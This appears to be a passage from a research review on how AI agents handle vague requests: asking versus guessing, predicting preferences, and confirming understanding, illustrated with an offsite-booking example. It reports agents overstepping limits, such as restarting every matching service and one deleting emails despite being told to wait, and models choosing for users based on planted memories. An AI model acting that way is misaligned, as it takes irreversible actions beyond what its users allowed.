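With some reasoning switched on, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to answer every plausible reading of a question at once, instead of asking which was meant or guessing. For the question about Santa, it listed actors from five versions of the story. These answers scored higher than those of every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length.

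Covering every interpretation of a request works well when it only makes the answer a paragraph longer. The agent planning the offsite could do something similar by placing free holds on both the country house and the hotel, but only until one of them requires a deposit.

### Giving the search for gaps to a second agent

If an agent focuses on the work and neglects gaps in the request, a second agent can look for them. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this design in *Ask or Assume?*, using software faults with shortened descriptions from the same collection that Vijayvargiya and colleagues used. One agent explored and edited the code, while another, the intent agent, monitored the record of that work for missing information.

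With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair fixed 69.4% of the faults, and a single agent doing both jobs fixed 61.2%. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article that explains the study to users of OpenAI's Codex, reports that an agent with nobody to ask fixed 54.8% and one with the full descriptions fixed 70.4%. The pair therefore recovered about 94% of the loss from the missing information, and the single agent recovered about 41%.

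The pair asked no questions on 31% of the tasks and fixed 77% of those, about the same share as the agent that could not ask. This suggests that it mostly avoided asking when no question was needed. On the other tasks, it asked roughly three questions each.

The pair also timed its questions better. It asked 42% of them early in the work and 43% in the middle, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had probably already committed to an approach. For the offsite, better timing would mean asking about clients while comparing venues rather than after choosing the country house.

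Some of the gain may also come from the extra computation two agents use rather than from separating the jobs. The success rate also doesn't measure the burden on the person, which differed greatly between models. Kimi K2.6 reached the same 69.4% as Claude in this design, but it asked on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.7 questions. If each question is equally burdensome, Claude's version is clearly better.

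### Asking the person or looking it up

An agent should look up some missing information instead of asking a person for it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,022 steps from τ-Bench, the test with shop and airline customers, and sorted them by where the missing information was. It was in the company's systems or rules in 89% of cases and had to come from the customer in the other 11%.

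When a customer asks to move to a later flight, an agent that only looks things up can find the booking and the available flights, but it has to guess what "later" means and may book the wrong one. Asking the customer would prevent that mistake, but an agent that only asks questions would also ask for a ticket number it could have looked up.

Their system, called ProUR, tells these gaps apart by measuring uncertainty about the agent's next action. It samples five interpretations of what the customer wants and estimates how likely each possible action is under each interpretation. It then splits the uncertainty into two parts:

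entropy of the next action = disagreement between interpretations + average entropy within each interpretation

Suppose the agent considers two interpretations of the manager's request equally likely, and would certainly book the country house under one and the hotel under the other. The entropy is one bit, all of it from disagreement between the interpretations, and only the manager can resolve it. Now suppose that both interpretations call for a country house, but the agent gives two houses equal probability because it doesn't know which is free. The entropy is again one bit, but the interpretations agree, so the agent should check availability.

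If the disagreement is above a set threshold, ProUR asks the person. Otherwise, if the remaining entropy is above a second threshold, it looks something up. If neither is above its threshold, it acts. ProUR settles the person's goal first because the goal may determine what to look up.

ProUR avoids one fault of information gain. If work and rest both lead to the same booking, the agent doesn't ask which one the person meant, because the next action is the same either way. But ProUR still doesn't account for the stakes, so doubt about which coach company to hire counts as much as doubt about which city to book.

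The table shows how often an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small model, completed its tasks, averaged over the shop and the airline.

| Design | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| With questions to the customer only | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| With look-ups only | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| With a model told to choose between them | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| ProUR | 28.2% | 21.3 |

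ProUR averaged 2.2 questions and 4.8 look-ups per task. It scored three points higher on average than asking alone, and the airline half of that average comes from only 50 tasks, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The gain over no help is more certain because it also appeared with stronger agents. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 37.1% to 48.2%.

We should not expect the 89% figure to hold for every task. Customers in τ-Bench have a definite goal, and the company's database contains most of the information the agent needs. The manager's purpose is not in any database, so she must supply a larger share of the information missing from her request.

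When an agent acts through software tools, the tools can also show what information is missing. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues calculate uncertainty over the details a tool needs and the values each can take. A booking tool that requires a date, a venue and a number of guests gives the agent three things to settle. But it would not prompt the agent to ask about stairs unless it had a field for access.

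### The case for acting first

Agents can often do without asking, which is easy to overlook because many of the studies so far reward them for it. In the study by Edwards and Schuster, an agent with nobody to ask still fixed more than half of the faults from vague descriptions. An agent that stopped to ask about each gap would have interrupted someone many times needlessly.

Acting first can also bring out unspoken preferences that a question would miss. A provisional booking gives the manager something specific to react to, and her reaction may reveal a requirement that neither she nor the agent had thought of.

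On average, acting first is better when the agent is usually right and its mistakes are easy to fix. REVOIR's results fit this, since its answers were slightly better when it relied more on corrections and less on questions. For a draft email or a list of possible venues, showing the person a first attempt is often the best way to find out what they want.

However, how often a guess is right varies greatly between tasks. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* also describes ClarEval, a set of programming problems with missing or ambiguous details. Solutions passed 9% of the time when the instructions were ambiguous and 89% of the time after someone clarified them. An agent that usually acted before asking would do badly on these problems, even though each attempt takes little effort.

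The stronger objection is that vague requests lead agents to take actions that cannot be undone. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 2,208 versions of requests to operate computer systems, many of them vague. In 56% to 68% of runs where the agents acted, they overstepped at least one limit on what they should have touched. For example, an agent told to restart "the failing service" might find three services that fit and restart them all.

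Even a small chance of being wrong can justify a question when a correction would come too late, such as before the agent does a restart that could cut off customers, deletes the only copy of a file or tells a client that an event is happening. An agent making a booking can search, draw up a shortlist and place a provisional hold without asking, then check with the person before it pays the deposit.

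### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Companies that build agents give them guidance about this choice, but not a formula. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It tells assistants to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals", and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to the idea of the value of information, because a question is most useful when the right action depends on what the user wants.

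OpenAI has revised the document since then, including on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and use judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

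The new subsection gives the agent another source to consult before it asks. If the manager complained about an airport hotel last year, the agent may not need to ask about airport hotels now. But an old remark can also mislead the agent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, so the earlier advice on clarifying questions probably still reflects OpenAI's approach.

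Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) generally favours good values and judgement over "strict rules and decision procedures". The company wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any rules it needs. On that approach, Claude should weigh the interruption to the manager against the risk of a wrong booking, but need not calculate either. A model can apply such judgement to drawbacks that nobody has quantified, but a person cannot easily check why it decided not to ask. With REVOIR, the manager could at least see that the agent had given a client event a probability of 2%.

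Guidance of this kind describes how the companies want their products to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The finished products that Trinh, Luu and colleagues tested, for example, seldom asked questions at their default settings.

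## Can an agent predict a person's answers instead of asking?

Even after a good intake, the agent will not have asked the manager most questions about the offsite, such as whether she would rather have dinner brought in or cook together, or how early she would start the day. It could guess many of the answers from what she has already told it.

The agent can use such guesses to fill in answers she never gave, which saves her time. This is only safe if the guesses are good. To test them, the agent can write down what it expects her to say, ask her, and compare its guess with her answer.

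*Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (2023) proposes predicting most of a person's preferences from what other users want, and asking the person to confirm the prediction when a preference is critical. Constant questions annoy people until they answer automatically just to dismiss the questions, so an agent that asks less may get more truthful answers.

### How to score the predictions

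An agent could combine the two uses as follows:

1. It lists the questions it would like answered and groups them by topic.
2. It writes down a predicted answer to each, with a probability, before it asks anything.
3. It picks a few questions from each topic at random and asks them without showing its predictions.
4. It scores the predictions, topic by topic.
5. Where they hold up, it fills in the remaining answers. Where they fail, it asks about everything that matters.

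The Brier score is a common way to do the scoring. Each outcome counts as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose the agent makes ten predictions about the manager and gets seven right. Its score depends on how sure it said it was:

| Stated probability | Score for each right prediction | Score for each wrong one | Average with seven of ten right |
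|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At 90% confidence, the agent does no better than if it had assigned 50% every time, because its overconfidence cancels the benefit of the information it had about her. An agent that fills in answers at 90% confidence will also skip questions it should have asked.

The average may not show which kinds of predictions the agent got wrong. Suppose the agent got all five predictions about practical matters right, but only two of the five about how the team would spend its evenings. At 90% confidence, the practical predictions average a score of 0.01 and the evening ones 0.49. The agent can fill in the parking and the start time, but it should ask about the evenings.

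These samples are small, so chance could explain some of the results. An agent whose stated confidence of 90% is accurate will still get seven or fewer answers out of ten right about 7% of the time. It would get two or fewer out of five right less than 1% of the time, so the failure on evenings is probably real. The success on practical matters is less certain, because an agent that is right only 70% of the time would get all five right about one time in six.

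The agent also has to know more about this manager than about managers in general. If 70% of managers would give the predicted answers anyway, an agent that had never met her could say 70% each time and score the same 0.21. The Brier skill score corrects for this:

skill = 1 − (agent's score ÷ score from general knowledge alone)

Here the skill is zero. The test questions must also be new. If the manager has said that a colleague uses a wheelchair, predicting that the manager will refuse a room up a flight of stairs only tests whether the agent used what it was told.

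Ten test questions are a lot for one offsite. The method makes more sense for an agent that will work for the same person for months and can spread the questions over several tasks.

### What a long interview lets a model predict

The largest test of predictions from interviews is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with the story of their lives. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and circumstances, and took it again two weeks later. In the revised version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 read what each person had said in the interview and predicted their answers to 150 of the survey questions.

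To keep the survey questions new, the researchers compared each one with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all, and removed 27 that overlapped.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
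| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People changed about one answer in five within two weeks, so no model could be expected to predict every answer correctly. Predictions based on the interview matched people's answers about 87% as well as people matched their own when asked again. Using both the interview and the survey raised this to about 92%. An earlier version of the study reported 85% for the interview alone.

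These percentages overstate how well the model predicts individuals, because giving everybody the most common answer is already 75% as accurate as people themselves. A fairer measure is how much of the 20-point gap in accuracy between that baseline and people themselves the model closed. It closed half the gap using the interview, and two thirds using the interview and survey together.

For 200 of the participants, the model also gave probabilities, and these were well calibrated. Participants gave about 70% of the answers to which it had assigned a 70% probability. The older models tested by Choudhury and colleagues were less well calibrated because they were overconfident. But good calibration doesn't show that a model can predict a particular person's answers well. The probabilities were just as well calibrated when the model had only demographic details such as age and gender, yet its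 skill score was then 0.03, compared with 0.21 when it had the interview and 0.28 when it had all the information.

Much shorter records did nearly as well. A random fifth of the transcript, about 24 minutes of talk, gave 67.1%, and a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%. This is encouraging for an agent that works from a half-page brief, but the brief has to cover the right subjects. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would help little in predicting what someone wants from exercise.

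The interviews did not help the model predict how people played games for real money, in which they chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Its predictions were no closer than if it had predicted the average choice for everybody. The model relied on what people said about themselves, which seems to be a poor guide to what they do when their money is at stake. The same could be true of the manager's spending. Three of the researchers founded a company that sells simulations of people, but only after they had collected the data.

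### Weaker results for individuals

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much less in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They tested "digital twins", language models that each receive one real person's answers to more than 500 questions and then answer as that person. Across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 means every answer matched exactly. That was only slightly more than twins that knew only demographic facts (0.746) or nothing about the person (0.734). Random answers scored 0.629.

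The twins' answers also correlated only weakly with the people's, at 0.20 on average. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they measured something easier. Suppose an agent predicts how much each of twenty managers wants lunch, parking and karaoke. If nearly everyone wants lunch and hardly anyone wants karaoke, its predictions will correlate strongly with each manager's answers across the three questions, even if it predicts the same for all twenty. Peng and colleagues measured the correlation across people, one question at a time. In this example, that would test whether the predictions distinguish the managers who want karaoke from those who don't.

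An agent that serves one manager needs to pass the harder test, because it can already give her what most people want without asking her any personal questions. On that test, the full twins beat the demographic twins, 0.20 to 0.15, so the extra answers carried some information about the individual.

Park and colleagues later checked their own simulations for the same faults. Given only demographic facts, the model agreed with a generic respondent 75% of the time and with the real person 61%. Given the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the generic respondent 64% of the time and with the real person 73%. A newer model may explain some of the difference from the twins. Another likely reason is that the General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which the interviews covered, while many of the 19 studies asked about topics that had little to do with what the twins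 had been told, such as hiring algorithms. If so, an agent that knows the manager's taste in venues can probably predict her reaction to another venue, but not how she would want it to handle a complaint from a colleague.

Models also tend to predict people's answers as if people had the models' knowledge. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) predicted older Europeans' answers about retirement. Its simulated respondents gave too few wrong answers and too few "don't knows" to questions with a correct answer. Giving the model about 175 of each person's other answers reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. An agent with this tendency would assume the manager knows that large houses often require a two-night stay, so it wouldn't tell her.

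### Predicting from choices instead of descriptions

If what people say about themselves is a poor predictor of their choices, their past choices may be a better one. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two. In the study, 267 people chose between two lotteries 13 times, for example between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They could see their past choices as they wrote, and money depended on the result. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which the agent had to predict.

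Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from the old ones and 71% from the written instructions. With no information about the person, it predicted 65%. The difference between using old choices and using instructions is small but reliable, and it shrank when people wrote better instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions itself, after seeing a person's choices, they worked about as well as the choices did, at 73%. The preferences could therefore be put into words, but people's own instructions captured them less fully. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546.

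As few as two choices could match a person's instructions if the choices were difficult. Two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better, were not enough. The manager's "no" to an airport hotel is also an easy choice, because most people would say the same. The agent would learn more by asking her to choose between a farmhouse an hour away and a plainer barn nearby.

The better method also varied from person to person. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of people, written instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When Ellis and Huang let people decide which kind of agent should act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not reliably above chance. The manager's opinion on whether the agent should go by her words or her past bookings is therefore weak evidence of which would work better. The agent can find out by predicting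 a few of her choices each way and comparing the scores.

People's written instructions and their choices pointed to different lotteries in about a quarter of cases. When an agent had both, it followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4. So if the manager asks for "somewhere nice, not too corporate" but has booked conference hotels three years running, the agent's choice may depend on which company's model it runs on.

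Lotteries are an easy case for this method because a few numbers describe each option completely. Venues differ in ways nobody has listed, and she may have booked the conference hotels because nothing else was available.

### Learning from experts' decisions

Skilled decisions are harder to reduce to a few numbers. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* studied how maths tutors respond to children's mistakes, such as saying that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. GPT-4o read 320 exchanges, each with a novice's reply and an expert's better one, and wrote a list of steps for replying well. The paper compared this list with a three-step framework that other researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors.

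The model then used each set of guidance to answer 122 mistakes it had not seen. The steps drawn from real replies produced answers that scored about a quarter of a point higher, on a scale of ten. Among people with no experience of tutoring maths, those who read these steps also came about half a point closer to the experts than those who read the experts' own framework.

The results are weaker than the title suggests. Most of the gain was in tone. The steps began with acknowledging the pupil's effort, which the experts did but had not listed as a separate step in their framework. The replies were not reliably more useful to the pupil in either test. General advice on correcting students, taken from two universities' websites, scored about as well overall, although it led to less useful replies. GPT-4o both wrote and scored the replies, and experienced tutors who checked its ratings agreed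 with them more on warmth than on usefulness.

The study also scored the replies on quality, not on whether they matched what a given expert would have said. Some of the model's replies scored higher than the experts' own, which could not happen on a test of prediction. The study is therefore evidence that a model can learn good practice from a record of decisions. But an agent acting for a particular manager needs to know what she would do, including where her taste departs from good practice.

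It may also need more examples than she can supply. Guidance from three or fewer exchanges gave unstable results, at or below the level of the experts. Two choices were enough with lotteries, but offsites and replies to a confused child vary in many more ways.

### What happens when the person sees the prediction

The agent could save time by showing the manager its guesses and letting her correct them, but she might agree with answers she would not have given if asked.

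*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a task with no single right answer. In the study, 410 people labelled quotations from community conversations by theme, such as distrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation, and the majority decided which labels it got. When people worked without suggestions, their labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When others saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, even when they were told the suggestions came from an AI. The people who saw suggestions were no faster than those who didn't, but they felt more confident.

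The effect was large enough to change the findings. People assigned one theme, that decisions about vaccination were based on data, to 4 of the 200 quotations when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw the suggestions.

Showing people the predictions also makes the agent seem more accurate than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which HiL-Bench also uses. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against labels it had influenced. An agent that shows the manager its predictions and counts how often she agrees will likewise overestimate how well it knows her.

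These people had little at stake and were judging someone else's words. The manager may hold her own preferences more firmly, especially those she has thought about. She is probably most open to influence on questions where she has no settled view. Wrong entries in the brief on those questions are also the hardest to notice later.

The order in which people read information also affects their opinion. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 278 people judged four products from real Amazon descriptions, customer reviews and an AI summary of the reviews. Whichever source they read first anchored their opinion. The AI summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People said they found the reviews more helpful even when the summary had changed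 their opinion more, so the agent can't find out by asking the manager whether it has influenced her.

A smaller finding in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) supports the same conclusion. People who saw a suggested number before the background information gave estimates closer to that number than people who saw it afterwards.

Even a hidden prediction can affect people who know it exists. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people two boxes. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted the person would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Yet 41% of people took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided its contents.

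In that game, the money depended on the prediction. That isn't true of a question about dinner, so the effect on the manager would probably be weaker. A later round of the experiment is closer to her situation. The AI made the same prediction five times in a row, whatever the person did, and its overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because people adapted to it. Those who kept finding Box B empty learned to take both boxes. Similarly, if the agent offers the manager only farmhouses, she will start choosing among farmhouses, and its prediction that she likes them will seem more accurate every year.

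But suggestions can also help people. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) reports a user study in which 40 people looked for housing with and without suggested options. With suggestions, they stated more preferences and made more accurate decisions, in slightly less time. They also chose places that cost 7% more, which could mean that they had discovered what they wanted or that the suggestions had steered them. The same doubt applies to the labels. Some people may have agreed with GPT-4 because it pointed out a theme they had missed.

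The agent can keep most of the benefit by asking before it shows its prediction. It records the prediction, asks the question in neutral words, and notes the answer, and then it can reveal what it expected. Suppose the manager says that the team should cook together, then sees that the agent expected a caterer and remembers that the last shared kitchen was a disaster. The agent puts the caterer in the brief, because that is now what she wants, but still scores its prediction as wrong.

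If the agent shows a person the answers it filled in without asking, she sees its prediction before giving her own answer. The agent should therefore mark these entries as its own guesses and treat her agreement as weaker evidence than an unprompted answer. The 2023 proposal to ask people to confirm predicted preferences on critical matters has the same problem. An honest answer matters most in those cases, so the agent should ask an open question instead.

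### Predicting a choice and having permission to make it

A good forecast of a person's decision does not give the agent the authority to make it. Suppose the agent passes its tests and estimates a 95% chance that the manager would approve the farmhouse. A value-of-information calculation would give it little reason to ask her, but the deposit is her company's money, so the decision is still hers. She may also want to be asked, even when the answer is obvious to both of them.

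The evidence behind the agent's 95% also matters. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same probability can justify different actions, depending on its basis. A home assistant that has often seen someone dim the lights in the same circumstances might dim them itself. If it is relying mostly on what other people do, it should only suggest dimming them, or ask. The paper also proposes that an assistant give the basis for a guess, such as "you accepted it on the last three workdays", because people can correct that more easily than a percentage alone. The paper reports no experiment, but the distinction is sound, because a guess based on other managers is more likely to be wrong about this one in a way that the probability does not show.

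Models sometimes treat knowing a user's preference as permission to decide for them. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested 20 questions whose right answer depends on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. With nothing relevant in memory, the models almost always explained the trade-off, and they picked an option for the user in at most 3% of answers. When the memory contained a preference for short answers, Gemini picked an option in 38% of answers and DeepSeek in 33%. When the researchers instead planted a preference that the user could not see, those figures rose to 80% and 95%, respectively. In that test, Gemini told a parent to take the train to Edinburgh with two young children, without explaining the trade-off.

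The manager can give permission in advance so that she doesn't have to approve every step. She might let the agent book any step-free venue under $5,000 that it can cancel free of charge, and have it ask about everything else. Within those limits, the agent can act on its predictions, and if one is wrong, it cancels the booking. The $6,000 farmhouse is over the price limit, so the agent asks about it, however sure it is of her answer.

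## How can an agent check that it has understood?

By now the brief for the offsite mixes things the manager said with things the agent inferred or guessed. The agent sends it to her and asks, "Is this right?" She reads it between meetings and answers, "Yes, looks great." She might well have given the same answer if the brief had contained a mistake.

### What a "yes" is worth

When people talk, they build up common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions they share and know that they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, point out that saying something doesn't add it to the common ground unless the listener also gives some sign of having understood. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies, "Have a car?" Her reply shows him that she hasn't fully understood, so his question isn't yet part of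 their common ground. The two carry on until both believe they have understood each other well enough for their purpose.

A listener who says "yeah" or "uh-huh" is mainly passing up the chance to correct a misunderstanding. A fitting reply is better evidence, because it is hard to give one without understanding, and so is describing the same thing in different words. For example, when one speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park, the other asks whether he means Joe Wright, and a mistake would be obvious to both.

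The manager's "yes", like the "uh-huh", is weak evidence that the agent has understood. She may have found no mistake, or not looked for one, or seen something slightly off and let it go. Her "yes" also shows at most that she understood the brief, not that the agent understood her. For better evidence, the agent has to produce something it would probably have got wrong if it had misunderstood.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how readily people accept a faulty answer. In its experiment, 180 people each handled three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. An AI assistant gave a prepared answer for each decision, and two of the three answers broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer. Half the participants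 first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, and the assistant's answer followed those preferences.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check its answers. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault involved something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it didn't. Asking good questions first may therefore make the manager less likely to catch mistakes in what the questions covered.

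The participants in the experiment didn't have to live with the result, and people who do may check more carefully. Zheng and colleagues also can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting an answer that suited the person's taste, but an agent that asks questions and uses the answers will produce both.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much the agent can learn from the manager's approval. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that its brief is right, and she behaves like the people who had answered questions. She would accept a correct brief 76% of the time and a faulty one 52% of the time, so her approval should raise the agent's confidence only from 80% to 85%. If she asks for a change without giving a reason, its confidence should fall only to 67%, because people also ask for changes to answers that meet every requirement. On average, her verdict removes 0.03 of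 the agent's 0.72 bits of uncertainty.

### Restating the request

The agent's simplest check is to repeat what it heard: "An offsite for your team of nine, in March, for at most $6,000." This catches a wrong month, a lost digit or a forgotten colleague. People do the same with details that have to be exact. Clark and Brennan describe British calls to directory enquiries in which customers repeated the number back over 70% of the time.

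Repeating a person's request in the same words won't clear up anything that was unclear in it. A manager who says "at most $6,000" may mean for the venue alone, or for the venue, food and coach together, and she would confirm "at most $6,000" either way. It helps a little if the agent uses different words, such as "$6,000 for everything, including food and the coach", because she can then correct it if she meant only the venue.

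Medicine has a well-known version of this check called teach-back. A nurse explains how to take a drug, the patient explains it back in their own words, and the nurse corrects any mistakes. In *Teach-back*, Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020) credit it with improving patients' knowledge and ability to look after themselves. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* reports that the benefits are most consistent for knowledge, self-care and keeping to treatment, and less consistent for readmission to hospital.

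Other evidence is weaker. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, a review of randomised trials, cites a pooled analysis of adult patients and their carers that found no consistent effect on knowledge. The analysis did find, with low or very low certainty, that patients became more confident and followed health advice better. Clinics also carry out teach-back in different ways, sometimes adding pictures or demonstrations, so it is hard to tell how much the restating contributes.

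Much of the reasoning behind teach-back fails when a machine does the restating. A patient who can explain a dose in their own words has probably understood it, but a language model can fluently paraphrase almost any request, including one it will go on to misapply. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which even a perfect restatement would not have helped. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, but it began deleting them. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it."

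The nurse also knows the right dose and is listening for mistakes, whereas the manager has to compare the agent's version with an intent she has only partly put into words, and she may be doing it on her phone. Predicting answers she has not yet given is a harder test of the agent's understanding than repeating answers she has given.

The agent would come closer to teach-back by asking the manager what she thinks she is approving. That would be tiresome for a team outing, but reasonable before an agent deletes a company's records.

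One advantage of agents is that their owners can easily check whether they carry out the procedure. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a 2019 study of trainee doctors who believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time.

### Checks that commit the agent to more

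The next four checks are stronger because they commit the agent to more, which gives a misunderstanding more chances to show. The order is a judgement based on that reasoning, because the experiments test only parts of it.

The agent can name the assumptions it has made. It might write, "I'm assuming that everyone stays one night, that your two contractors aren't coming, and that the $6,000 includes food." This shows the manager where the agent filled gaps without telling her. It misses assumptions the agent doesn't know it is making, such as that a venue with a ramp at the door is accessible throughout. The manager is also likely to give a long list a quick "yes", and she may adopt the agent's assumptions as her own, as many people did with GPT-4's suggested labels.

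Asking the manager to choose between two readings makes it harder for her to answer without thinking. She can't sensibly answer "yes" to "Is the $6,000 for the venue alone, or for the whole trip?", so she has to consider the question at least briefly. This is the best check for an ambiguity the agent has noticed. It fails when both readings are wrong, for example if finance set a limit per person, so the agent should allow "neither" as an answer. It also works badly if she hasn't decided and picks one just to move on.

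A plan can reveal mistakes that don't show up in any single entry of the brief. Each entry might be correct, yet a timetable would show that the last session ends at six, the drive home takes two hours and one colleague has to collect a child at seven. The agent should open the plan with the choices that are most likely to be wrong and would do the most harm if they were, because the manager may not read to the end. The number of nights should go first, since a mistake there could ruin the booking, and the coach company can go last.

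People may approve a plan too easily. *JumpStarter* (2024), which describes a planning assistant, reports 16 sessions in which every user accepted the top-level plan, but 83% of 107 drafts went through more than one version. This is what we would expect if people judge a concrete draft more easily than an outline, though the plans may simply have been good, and 16 sessions is a very small sample.

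The strongest of these checks is a small, reversible sample of the real work. For the offsite, the agent could place a free hold on the farmhouse, ask the owner for a video of the route from the car park to the dining table, and send a draft invitation to the manager alone. She can then react to the place itself. The sample also tests the facts, because the video may show a step on the route that the listing left out, and it tests the agent's actions as well as its writing.

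A sample still won't reveal problems that appear only at full scale. Placing a free hold doesn't show that finance takes ten days to approve a deposit, and if only the manager reads a draft, she won't learn from it that two colleagues dread sharing rooms.

### When people see a wrong plan

Plans and samples help only if the person tells the agent what is wrong with them. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as delivery routes, nurse rosters and flight schedules. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. A person called the operator holds the missing facts, for example that one vehicle must be back at the depot by 10:00. The agent can ask about specific facts, such as that vehicle's return time, and then submits a plan. If the operator rejects it, the agent may revise it twice.

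For each missing fact, a computer program works out how much harm not knowing it could do:

regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of the larger of (loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

A loss of 0 means the best possible plan, and a loss of 1 means a plan that nobody could carry out or that costs at least twice as much as the best. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether anyone on the team needs step-free access. A farmhouse with steps has a loss of 0 if nobody needs it and 1 if somebody does. A step-free barn that costs 10% more has a loss of 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The barn has the smaller worst-case loss, so the regret is 0.1. Unlike the value of information, this measure needs no probabilities, because it depends only on the worst case.

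Some of the missing facts are similar to others that have a regret of zero because they don't affect the best plan. In one task, the best plan depends on when the first vehicle returns but not on when the second does. For the offsite, a $6,000 limit on the venue would matter, but a $900 limit on the coach would not if every coach company charged less than that.

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. They were not experts in routes or rosters, so they received the missing facts as written notes, and the software could show them whether a plan would work. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to correct it. A simulated user not adjusted to behave like people left the fact out only 7% of the time.

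This weakens the case for acting first and letting the person correct the result. To correct a mistake usefully, the person has to notice it and then explain it. The participants had help noticing mistakes and still often failed to explain them. The manager has no software to tell her that a plan is wrong, and the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that she will miss some mistakes. When she does object, she may write only "no, that doesn't work". The earlier calculation of when to act first assumed that one correction repairs the mistake, so it should also count the extra exchanges needed to find out what she meant. Tests with overly helpful simulated users probably make corrections look easier than they are.

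The 43% may overstate the problem for other tasks. Participants were told to answer only questions about specific things, which could have discouraged them from volunteering facts, and the plans did not affect their own lives. Bare rejections were still useful, since the share of plans that could not work fell from 33% for the first plan to 8% for the last. An agent that gets a "no" should ask which part is wrong before it tries again.

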